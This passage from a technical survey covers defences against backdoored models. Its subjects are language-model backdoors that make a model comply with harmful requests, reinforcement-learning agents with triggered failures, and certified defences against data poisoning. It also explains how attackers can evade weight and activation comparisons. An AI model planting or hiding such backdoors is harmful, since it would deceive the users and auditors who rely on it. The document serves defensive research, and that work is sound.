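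In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) describe a defence in which the defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and the same purpose as the suspected one, and then trains the model to ignore the known trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same mechanism inside the model, this training should stop the unknown one from working too.

They tested this on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. From the middle layers onwards, triggers of the same type changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity between a word trigger and a style or syntax trigger was still 0.6 to 0.8. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B. The dummy trigger was a made-up word in every case.

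| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84 | 58 | 76 | 8 | 1 |
| Shakespearean style | 93 | 88 | 91 | 59 | 7 |
| A sentence structure | 78 | 24 | 77 | 16 | 2 |

BEEAR, which looks for a shift in the model's internal representations, came closest on the random string, but the model's general helpfulness rating fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, whereas it was 5.4 with the dummy backdoor. Training on refusals alone did much less than the dummy method, which suggests that the dummy method does more than make the model refuse more often. Results were similar on two other model families, although one of them, Mistral, lost about half a point of helpfulness.

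Iwahana and colleagues tested 99 prompts per condition and counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. The defender also has to know what the backdoor makes the model do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy did not reliably remove the unknown one. They did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and builds a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

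Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can sometimes suppress another that does something different. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Some switched the output to French or German, to capital or small letters, or to a positive or negative mood, and two produced a fixed sentence. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text did not suppress it, so the model had not simply forgotten the backdoor through extra training. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after any other kind was removed.

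Neither method has been tested on a trigger that is a topic, a date or a situation. Bouger and colleagues used only three-word strings as triggers, as did Lasnier and colleagues, who leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse mechanisms the model already has. Iwahana and colleagues tried words, styles and sentence structures. One of their triggers included "2024", but only as a string that had to appear together with a second, random string.

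Other work defines triggers in ways that exclude topics. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines a trigger as a set of strings with a rule for inserting them, and assumes that the defender knows both. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searches for an unknown trigger, but only among token sequences placed before the prompt.

There is some reason for optimism about topic triggers. Iwahana and colleagues found the similarity in the later layers, where the model produces the behaviour, and across quite different kinds of trigger. A topic trigger with the same purpose might show the same similarity. Price and colleagues also showed that ordinary safety training can work on at least one kind of trigger that has no fixed string.

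### Finding the topic

Petrowitsch and colleagues included a topic trigger in a study of backdoor detection. Their defender has both the suspect model and the public model the attacker started from, and compares them. Their best method takes the difference between the two models' weights, extracts the main directions of change at each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

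The researchers built five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. In 11 of 12 settings, the method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten. The test is easier than a real search because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among the other words in the lists.

An attacker can also evade each type of comparison. Penalising the model during training for any change on clean prompts defeats the methods that compare outputs or internal activity on ordinary text. Rearranging the model's hidden units defeats the comparison of weights. None of the methods tested withstood both. The method that looks for the trigger also ranked the trigger topic just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A highly ranked topic may therefore just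 be one the model was trained on, so the defender still has to prompt the model about it and check the response.

Questioning the model is more likely to reveal a trigger that is a topic than one that is a secret string. No tester will type three random Latin words by accident, but one who asks about a few thousand people, companies and issues may well come across the poisoned one. The tester then has examples of triggered and untriggered prompts, which Kaneko proved to be valuable.

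He argues that an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning trains the model on examples labelled by whether the trigger is present. If this succeeds, the model behaves differently when the trigger is present, so it is itself a classifier for the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can train a classifier in the same way. If the trigger follows a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either. The argument doesn't cover the digital-signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their supplier builds it into the model directly.

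Kaneko first tested this with lists of 16 numbers and 10,000 triggered examples. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's four models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data without learning the rule.

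With triggers from earlier attacks, the attacker and the defender again did about equally well:

| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy (%) | Defender's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence structure | 86 | 84 |
| A writing style | 79 | 80 |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90 | 88 |

Kaneko did not test a topic, but the proof applies to any condition that an attacker plants through labels, provided the defender can tell from an answer whether the backdoor activated. The proof is about recognising the trigger, not removing the behaviour, but a defender who can recognise triggered prompts can at least block them. The proof does not cover the inferred trigger of Betley and colleagues, because it requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the prompts that later test the backdoor, and their training examples never mentioned 1984.

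## What if the trigger is a sequence of actions or an unfamiliar state?

A robot or a game-playing program makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it meets next. Reinforcement learning trains such systems, called agents, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and may receive a reward. In the video game Pong, the state includes the positions of the ball and paddles, an action might be moving the paddle up, and a reward might be a point. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

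Three kinds of trigger matter here:

- A patch on an observation. The attacker alters what the agent sees, for instance by adding a white square of three by three pixels to the corner of the screen.
- An unfamiliar state. The agent meets a situation that never arises in normal operation, such as a sensor reading far outside its usual range.
- A sequence of moves by another agent. In BackdooRL, an attack that Wang and others published in 2021, two simulated robots compete, and the victim starts to fail after its opponent makes a particular series of moves.

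*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls a trigger instant if a single step activates it and sequential if it extends over several steps. A patch or an unfamiliar state is normally instant, while an opponent's moves are sequential. A sequential trigger can last for tens or hundreds of steps, according to *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026).

### What can smoothing guarantee for a policy?

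Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy receives it. The agent acts on one noisy observation per step, without a vote. The guarantee covers the total reward for the episode, so it can hold even if an attack changes some of the actions. This suits a game like Pong, where a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away.

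The attacker may alter any observation, as long as the changes over the whole episode stay within a budget B:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … + ‖εₜ‖²) ≤ B,

where εᵢ is the change to the i-th observation. Suppose the smoothed agent achieves some result, such as winning, with a probability of at least p when nobody interferes. Under any attack within the budget, it still achieves that result with a probability of at least

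Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that normally wins 95 per cent of its games is guaranteed a win rate of at least 74 per cent if B equals σ, and at least 36 per cent if B equals 2σ.

The formula is the same as for pictures, but the proof is harder because the attacker can adapt. The attacker can learn something from each action about the noise the agent has just received, and use it to choose the next alteration. The noisy observations then no longer follow a Gaussian distribution shifted by a fixed amount, which Cohen and colleagues' proof requires. Kumar and colleagues prove that no adaptive attacker can do more damage than one who uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. They also construct a one-step game in which the attack does exactly as much damage as the bound allows, so no general formula can give a stronger guarantee.

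The defender works out this guarantee before deployment by playing clean episodes and estimating p. This avoids the problem of the missing clean counterpart, but it requires trial episodes that are free of triggers and a policy that plays well under noise. Kumar and colleagues trained their policy with noise, but a seller may not have.

They tested the method on Pong, the road-crossing game Freeway and two simple control tasks, playing 10,000 episodes for each certificate. In Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, the guaranteed reward was higher than an undefended agent's reward under an actual attack with the same budget. But this version of Pong ended after one goal, which takes around 100 steps. In the full game, played to 21 goals, the certificate was too weak to be useful. An attacker who makes changes of the same size in every round needs a total budget that grows with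 the square root of the number of rounds, and the agent cannot tolerate noise that grows to match.

The same growth limits protection against patches. The Pong agent sees greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a white square of three by three pixels on a black corner requires a budget of 3 for one frame and 30 for 100 frames. Even if the agent won all 10,000 trial rounds, the defender could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. To guarantee that the agent still wins half its rounds, σ would have to be 0.87 for one frame and 8.7 for 100 frames. Even 0.87 is close to the full brightness range, and the ball covers only a few pixels.

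### When every observation is true

The budget in Policy Smoothing counts only false observations. When the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, the victim sees those moves accurately, so the attack uses none of the budget. The theorem still doesn't protect the victim, because it compares the same game with and without false observations, and the opponent is part of the game. A win rate measured against one opponent therefore doesn't guarantee any win rate against another who plays differently.

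An unfamiliar state counts against the budget only if the attacker produces it by changing the observation. If the attacker tampers with a sensor so that it reports an impossible temperature, the certificate covers the false reading as long as the change is small enough. If the attacker heats the room instead, the reading is true and the certificate does not apply.

A defender might instead try to smooth over the opponent's moves, measuring distance by the number of changed moves (the Hamming distance). Suppose there are four possible moves and the victim's backdoor has two triggers, each four moves long.

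| Opponent's moves | Moves that differ from the first row | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|
| left, left, right, forward | 0 | Falls over |
| left, left, right, back | 1 | Plays on |
| back, right, left, left | 4 | Plays on |
| right, right, left, back | 4 | Falls over |

Changing a single move can turn ordinary play into a fall, while two sequences with no moves in common can have the same effect. The distance between two sequences therefore does not indicate how harmful they are.

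As with text, action sequences a small edit distance apart can have different results and call for different responses, even when there is no backdoor. A robot arm can move a glass across a table by lowering, gripping, lifting and turning, but if it releases instead of gripping, the glass stays where it was. A certificate that covers one changed move would force the victim to respond in the same way to every sequence that differs from the original by one move. A competent wrestler cannot do that, because an opponent who steps left calls for a different response from one who steps right.

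### States that normal operation never reaches

Instead of smoothing, a defender could watch the agent at work for a long time, but recent attack papers make an assumption that rules this out. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a simulator with a hidden flaw, so that any agent trained in it acquires a backdoor. The paper requires the set S of states in the ordinary task and the set S_δ of their triggered versions to be disjoint, meaning that no state belongs to both.

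The attacker wants the agent to take a chosen action in triggered states, such as accelerating into an intersection, and to earn about as much reward in ordinary states as an honestly trained agent would. A policy can achieve both aims completely if the two sets of states are disjoint, but the aims could conflict in any state that belonged to both.

Records of normal operation may therefore contain no information about the backdoor. The probability of an episode is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action and the probability that the surroundings then change as recorded. If an honest policy and a backdoored one agree on every state in S, every episode that stays within S has the same probability under both, so even a million such episodes would not be evidence for one policy over the other.

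*PNAct* (2025), an attack on agents trained to respect safety limits, similarly divides states into normal and triggered ones. The backdoored policy takes safe actions in normal states and unsafe actions in triggered states. Chen and colleagues apply this division to sequential triggers by including in the state whether the trigger is active. Two moments in a wrestling match can then look identical but be different states because the opponent's previous moves differed.

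Not every paper makes this assumption, and real policies may not fit it perfectly. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats triggered states as a subset of the ordinary state space, so normal operation could reach one by accident. If that happened in one episode in 10,000, a defender who watched 1,000 episodes would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Rathbun and colleagues' definition of stealth also compares only the two agents' expected rewards, not their individual actions, so a backdoored agent may behave a little differently even in ordinary states.

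Triggered states can be disjoint from normal ones and still be close to them. A triggered state can differ from a normal one by a single pixel, in which case smoothing may cover it, or by any larger amount. Noise can also push an ordinary observation outside S, where the defender has no evidence of how the policy behaves.

### Can projection remove the trigger?

The disjointness that hides a backdoor also gives the defender an opening, because a triggered state is one that normal operation never produces. The defender cannot list every normal state but can learn the directions in which normal states vary. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a defence with a proof. It has three steps:

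1. Run the policy in a trusted environment without triggers and record the states.
2. Find the directions along which these states vary. Together they make up the "safe subspace".
3. During deployment, project each observed state onto the safe subspace, which removes everything that points in any other direction, and give the result to the policy.

Suppose a robot's state consists of three numbers. In clean operation the first two, its position on the floor, vary between 0 and 10, and the third is always 0. The safe subspace is then the set of states whose third number is 0. If a trigger adds 500 to the third number, projecting the state onto this subspace sets that number back to 0, which removes the trigger. Projection would do this for a change of any size, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 could not cover a change of 500.

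The proof assumes that the trigger is entirely perpendicular to the safe subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which uses the same approach to protect agents that control mobile phone networks, also assumes that triggered states have a bounded average size and that the policy's output does not change too quickly when its input changes. These two conditions matter because a subspace estimated from a sample is never exact, so a small part of the trigger can get through.

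The defence fails when the trigger lies within the safe subspace. Suppose the robot's backdoor activates when the first number is 50. In clean operation that number never goes above 10, so the trigger state is disjoint from the normal states. But it is still in the safe subspace, so projection leaves it unchanged. The same is true of an opponent's moves, which change positions and speeds that also vary in ordinary play. The attacker needs only disjointness, which is a weaker condition than the proof's requirement that the trigger be perpendicular to the safe subspace.

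The proof also requires a lot of clean data. The number of clean interactions that guarantees a policy within ε of the best possible one grows in proportion to

D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

where D is the number of entries in the state and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. For one frame of 84 by 84 pixels, D is 7,056. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. Allowing an error of 10 then takes about 7 billion interactions, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves out. Chen and colleagues used 12,000 clean steps when they tested projection on Atari games, so the proof says little about their results.

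A small sample can still be enough in practice. *ORAN-DEFEND* reports full recovery with eight clean states. Eight states span at most eight directions, so the clean states in that test were probably very simple. Two 2026 comparisons on video games disagree. The table gives their average scores, but the two comparisons don't score the games on the same scale.

| Test | No trigger: undefended / projected | With trigger: undefended / projected |
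|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Breakout | 445 / 212 | 33 / 221 |
| Yu and colleagues, Space Invaders | 722 / 282 | 114 / 429 |
| Yu and colleagues, Seaquest | 1,663 / 902 | 141 / 825 |
| Chen and colleagues, Breakout | 22.9 / 21.5 | 16.3 / 21.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, Pong | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.97 |

In both comparisons, projection recovered part of the lost score. In Yu and colleagues' tests, however, the agent also lost about half its score or more when there was no trigger, which they attribute to applying the projection to every state. Projection discards whatever varied too little in the clean sample, which in a video game could include a small but important object. The two groups used different policies, so it is unclear whether the difference in results comes from the games, the number of directions kept or the implementation.

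### Searching for the sequence

Projection cannot remove an opponent's moves, but a defender with a simulator can search for the sequence of moves that lowers the victim's reward the most. Chen and colleagues' method, Plan2Cleanse, does this by building a tree of possible moves, trying them in the simulator and spending more trials on the branches that have lowered the reward the most so far. It needs no access to the policy's weights.

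If the opponent later makes a move close to one in a known trigger, the defence stops relying on the policy. It simulates several alternative actions a few steps ahead and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Otherwise, the policy plays as usual.

Chen and colleagues tested the search on simulated races between robots and on a simulated mobile phone network. They repeated each search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each, and counted how often it found at least one working trigger. They compared it with random search and *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which trains a second agent to provoke failures. The table gives success rates in per cent.

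| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Humanoid robots | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Network, backdoor responds almost every time | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Network, responds with medium frequency | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Network, rarely responds | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

The search found no triggers in policies without a backdoor. With humanoid robots, the trigger reduced the victim's win rate to 34.7 per cent and the defence raised it to 53.3 per cent. An agent without a backdoor won only 47.0 per cent, so some of the gain must come from planning ahead rather than from countering the trigger. With four-legged robots, the win rate under the defence was only 31.3 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for PolicyCleanse. Replanning an action took about 2,000 simulated steps for either kind of robot.

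There is no proof that the search will find a trigger, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare ones. With four possible moves, a defender can try all 256 sequences of length four, but there are about a trillion of length 20. The reward can guide the search only if part of the trigger already does some harm. A trigger that works like a password, with no effect until the last move is correct, provides no such guidance. The defender also needs a trustworthy simulator, but Rathbun and colleagues' attack starts with an untrustworthy one.

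### Watching for unusual behaviour

BehaviorGuard ignores the trigger and monitors the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues first record how likely the policy is to choose each action in clean runs. At each later step t, they calculate a drift score:

½ Σ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

where pₜ,ₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its average and standard deviation in the clean runs. (They also add a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose an agent chooses "left" with an average probability of 0.3 and "right" with 0.7, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary step with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 scores 1. If a trigger changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 36.

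A step counts as suspicious if its score is higher than 95 per cent of the clean scores. After five suspicious steps in a row, the defence starts replacing the policy's actions, with a probability of one half at each step. In the single-agent version, the replacement is the most common action at the same point in the clean runs.

They tested the defence on four Atari games with patch triggers, three contests between simulated robots with BackdooRL triggers, and two cooperative teams with a visual texture as the trigger. The table shows a selection.

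| Task | No trigger, undefended | Trigger, undefended | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (score) | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Seaquest (score) | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Sumo wrestling (wins, %) | 33.0 | 15.9 | 36.6 |
| Run to goal (wins, %) | 49.9 | 18.8 | 49.7 |
| A cooperative team (wins, %) | 99.1 | 21.9 | 96.9 |

Performance without a trigger hardly changed. The defence also recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance when the trigger was a patch that appeared in a different corner of the screen at each of four consecutive steps. SHINE and BIRD, which reconstruct the trigger and retrain the policy, recovered 88 and 74 per cent.

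These are strong results for a method that needs neither a distance nor knowledge of the trigger, but no theorem supports them. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor always shifts the policy's behaviour slightly, even when the trigger is absent, because the policy has to prepare for reliable activation. That may be true of the attacks they tested, but a backdoored policy that matched a clean one on every ordinary state would show no such shift. They have not yet tested attackers who deliberately minimise the shift.

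The score also compares an action with the agent's average behaviour, not with what the current state requires. If a car is certain to accelerate in half its clean steps and certain to brake in the other half, both actions have an average probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every clean step scores 1. If a trigger makes the car accelerate when it should brake, that step also scores 1. Even a visible shift would go uncorrected for the first four steps, which may be enough for a crash.

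The replacement actions may suit video games better than other settings. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could win an Atari game that has no randomness by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Replaying the usual action for a given moment would work well there but poorly on a busy road. Yu and colleagues also say that the clean averages may need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents. This complicates a defence against BackdooRL, where the attacker is a new opponent, because a change in the agent's behaviour could come from a trigger or from an unfamiliar style of play.

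## Which defences need no distance, and what do they need instead?

A proof that doesn't use distance needs another assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Other defences assume that the attacker poisoned only a few training examples, that the correct answers follow a simple formula, or that the model belongs to a simple class of functions.

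### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts that share no examples and train one model on each part. The models then vote on every test input. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, determines which part the example goes into. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. Each example's part depends only on that example, so an attacker who inserts or removes one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

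Suppose 50 models vote on a road sign, 35 for "stop" and 15 for "speed limit". Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead of 20 by two. After nine switches the vote is 26 to 24 and "stop" still wins, but a tenth produces a tie. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class that comes first in a fixed list. The number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the winner c is therefore

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′))/2⌋,

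where n_c is the number of votes for c, the maximum runs over every other class c′, and t_c′ is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Here ρ is 10 if "stop" comes first and 9 if "speed limit" does, so nine is safe either way.

Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may insert the new one into another. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers nine inserted pictures, but only four existing pictures that the attacker adds a patch to. If the attacker changes only a picture's label, its pixel sum stays the same, so the picture stays in its part and affects only one vote.

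This argument does not depend on what the poisoned examples contain. It applies equally to a patch, a pair of sunglasses, a green car and an archaic style, however far they move the input. The certificate guarantees that a given test input gets the label it would have got if nobody had tampered with the training data.

### How much poison can a vote absorb?

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column lists the number of insertions and deletions at which half the test pictures are still both correctly classified and certified.

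| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Insertions and deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2, so more parts allow larger certificates but leave each model with less data. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures into 50 parts gives each model 1,000. Nine insertions are 0.018 per cent of the training set, while an attacker who poisons 1 per cent of it alters 500 pictures.

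The certificates are much larger if the defender can trust the pictures and only the labels may be wrong. Every model can then learn from all the pictures but use only the labels in its own part. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 90.3 per cent accurate and tolerated 124 wrong labels. With 1,000 parts, it was 89.0 per cent accurate and tolerated 392.

The green-car backdoor fits this assumption, because the attacker used 27 genuine photographs with the wrong label. A defender who ran the training could certify the predictions on most test pictures against 27 wrong labels. But green cars are rare, so the vote on them may be closer than usual and their certificates smaller.

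Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a similar guarantee for bagging, where the models train on random samples, or bags, that can overlap. With a training set of 60,000 examples, bags of 100, and a vote of 70 per cent to 30, the winner keeps its lead as long as fewer than 20 per cent of the bags contain a poisoned example. This condition holds for up to 133 altered examples, where each alteration counts only once. The certificate holds only with high probability, because nobody can train a model on every possible bag.

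With 1,000 models, each trained on a bag of 100 examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1 per cent on MNIST for 100 poisoned examples. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, it reached 96.95 per cent for 50 poisoned examples, while the noise-based method of Wang and colleagues certified no predictions. Jia and colleagues also prove that a larger certificate is impossible without assumptions about the learning algorithm.

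*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the earlier guarantees by using each small part of the data in several models. The certificates above treat each test input separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on it. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues instead calculate how many predictions a single poisoned training set could change at once.

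There may be little room to improve on voting over parts. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), it is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. For example, if a learner needs 1,000 examples to become accurate, 50,000 examples produce 50 accurate models, and an attacker has to corrupt about 25 of those models to change the vote.

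### What the vote does not cover

The certificate compares two predictions for the same triggered input, as RAB's does. It therefore protects against a backdoor only if the attacker would fail without poisoning any training data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The tennis ball from Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments can fool networks trained on clean data, so the vote could be unanimous for the wrong answer, which would then have a large certificate.

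The defender also has to run the training. The buyer of a finished model has only one voter, and a supplier who delivers 50 models may have put the same backdoor in all of them. A defender who builds on someone else's model still has to trust that model. Jia and colleagues significantly improved their CIFAR-10 results by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, but they had to assume that nobody had poisoned that network.

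### Splitting sentences instead of the data set

Text attacks often poison more sentences than such a vote can withstand. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) report in *TextGuard* that existing voting methods tolerate poison in less than 1 per cent of a text data set. Their defence divides the words of each sentence instead of the list of sentences.

1. A hash function assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of m groups. The word "cf" goes to the same group wherever it appears.
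2. The defender splits each training sentence into m fragments, one per group, and gives each fragment the label of the whole sentence. Within a fragment, the words follow a fixed order, such as their order in a dictionary.
3. The defender trains one classifier on each group's fragments. For a new sentence, each classifier labels its own fragment, and the majority wins.

Suppose there are nine groups and the vote is 7 to 2. A trigger of two words can affect at most two groups, so the winner keeps at least a 5 to 4 majority. A trigger of three words could reverse the result. The number of poisoned sentences hardly matters, since a thousand copies of "cf" all go to the same group. The guarantee also covers the trigger in the test sentence, whereas the guarantee from ordinary partition voting does not. Rearranging a sentence has no effect, because the fragments ignore the original word order.

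The drawback is that each classifier gets very little text, about two words of an average SST-2 sentence when there are nine groups. The argument is simplest when the poisoned sentences keep their correct labels, as in TextGuard's illustration. If the attacker relabels them, every fragment gets the wrong label, even those without a trigger word.

Pei and colleagues tested TextGuard on SST-2 against an attack that adds trigger words only to sentences that already have the target label. The attack success rate was 17.54 per cent with TextGuard and above 90 per cent with every earlier experimental defence they tried. The 17.54 per cent figure is an experimental result, not a certified limit.

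TextGuard counts distinct trigger words instead of measuring edit distance, so different triggers count as small. Turning "I loved every minute of this film" into "When I watched this film, I loved every minute" took eight word edits. Apart from punctuation, the change adds "when", "watched" and a second "I" and removes "of", so it affects at most four groups. If nine groups voted unanimously, their majority could just survive four changed votes. The archaic version took only six edits, but it adds five words and removes two, so it can affect up to seven groups.

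The formal guarantee is narrower, since it covers only attackers who can insert words from a fixed set and reorder the sentence, but not replace words freely. It must also account for every trigger word in the poisoned data, not only those in one sentence. A writing style or a topic can involve hundreds of words, which would soon reach every group.

### Correcting a program without finding its faults

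A buyer who cannot see the training data needs a different approach. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call theirs oblivious because it removes a backdoor without looking for it. It builds on a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs.

Take a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, which means that it returns the remainder after division by n. It is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

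P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

If all three calls are correct, the result is (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. For example, let n = 100, x = 27, y = 58 and u = 40. The program calculates 27 + 40 = 67, then 58 − 40 = 18, and then 67 + 18 = 85. It never calculates 27 + 58 directly, so a wrong answer to that sum would not affect the result.

All three calls are correct about 61 per cent of the time. The user repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common result. If n is large, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time after 101 rounds.

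This version assumes random errors, and a malicious supplier could easily defeat it. A supplier who corrupts every sum that starts with 27 affects only 1 per cent of sums when n is 100, but makes the first call wrong in every round. A defence against such a supplier needs each query to be distributed like an ordinary input.

The supplier has to keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs, or the buyer would notice. A query distributed like an ordinary input therefore rarely gets a corrupted answer, wherever the supplier has hidden the corrupted region. A query close to the suspect input has no such protection, which is the 2024 paper's objection to smoothing. It is difficult to find ordinary-looking queries whose answers together determine the answer at the suspect input, and doing so requires some structure in the ground truth.

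The result should be essentially the same as that of a clean model the defender could have chosen without seeing the supplied one. The clean model must be accurate on average but can still make ordinary mistakes. The buyer can test the supplied model's accuracy on random labelled examples, but generally has to assume that the ground truth has the required structure.

### Rebuilding the whole model

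The first theorem concerns inputs with n entries, each −1 or 1 and all combinations equally likely. Suppose a bank should approve an application (output 1) if at least two of three particular entries are 1, and refuse it (output −1) otherwise. This rule can be written as

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Any function of such inputs can be written as a sum of products of their entries, with each product multiplied by a coefficient. This sum is called the function's Fourier expansion. A function is τ-heavy if every non-zero coefficient in its expansion has an absolute value of at least τ. The bank's rule is τ-heavy with τ = ½.

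Each coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of the function's output multiplied by the corresponding product. A backdoor that reverses 0.1 per cent of the outputs can therefore change a coefficient by at most 0.002, which is far too little to hide a term with a coefficient of ½ or to create a new one. The defence uses this in three steps:

1. Query the supplied model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method for finding the products with large coefficients.
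2. Discard the supplied model and estimate the coefficients of those products from fresh labelled examples.
3. Add up the terms to get the new model.

The supplied model affects only the list of products, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. The distribution of possible new models is therefore almost identical whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. The number of queries grows polynomially in n and 1/τ.

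Cleaning a supplied model can be much faster than learning one from scratch. For decision trees that make at most log₂ n yes-or-no tests, τ is at least 2/n, and cleaning a supplied model takes polynomial time. The known method for learning such trees from random examples takes time that grows like n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

However, the theorem requires very high accuracy. For models that output 1 or −1, the error rate must be at most (τ/12)². This is about one error in 576 inputs for the bank's rule, and one in 360,000 for τ = 2/n and n = 100. To be 95 per cent confident that a model meets the second limit, a buyer would have to see it classify about a million labelled examples without a mistake.

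### Correcting one answer at a time

If the ground truth is close to linear, the defender can correct a single answer without rebuilding the model. Suppose the correct score for an input (a, b) is 3a + 2b. The suspect input (0.2, 0.1) should then score 0.8, but the supplier has made the model return 5 there and everywhere nearby.

The defender draws a random point, say (0.38, 0.34), and then a second point on the same ray from the suspect input, say (0.5, 0.5). The two points are at distances of 0.3 and 0.5 from the suspect input, and the model gives them the correct scores of 1.82 and 2.5. The score therefore rises by 0.68 over a distance of 0.2, or by 3.4 per unit. Going back along the ray to the suspect input gives

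1.82 − 0.3 × 3.4 = 0.8.

The defender repeats this with many pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers do no harm. The defender never queries the suspect input and does not choose points based on how close they are to it.

The theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region, so each query should be too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore draw the second point's distance r along the ray from the suspect input with a density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, and prove that this makes both points uniformly distributed over the region. Choosing the second point evenly along the ray would put too many points near the suspect input, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is far from any given point.

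This also makes the method sensitive to small errors, which is its main weakness. In 1,000 dimensions, half of these distances are more than 99.9 per cent of the way to the edge, so the two points are usually very close together, and extrapolating back from them magnifies small errors by a factor of order n. To guarantee an answer within δ of the clean model's at every input, the theorem requires the supplied model to be within δ/(20n) of the correct value on 99 per cent of inputs. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this tolerance is 0.000005.

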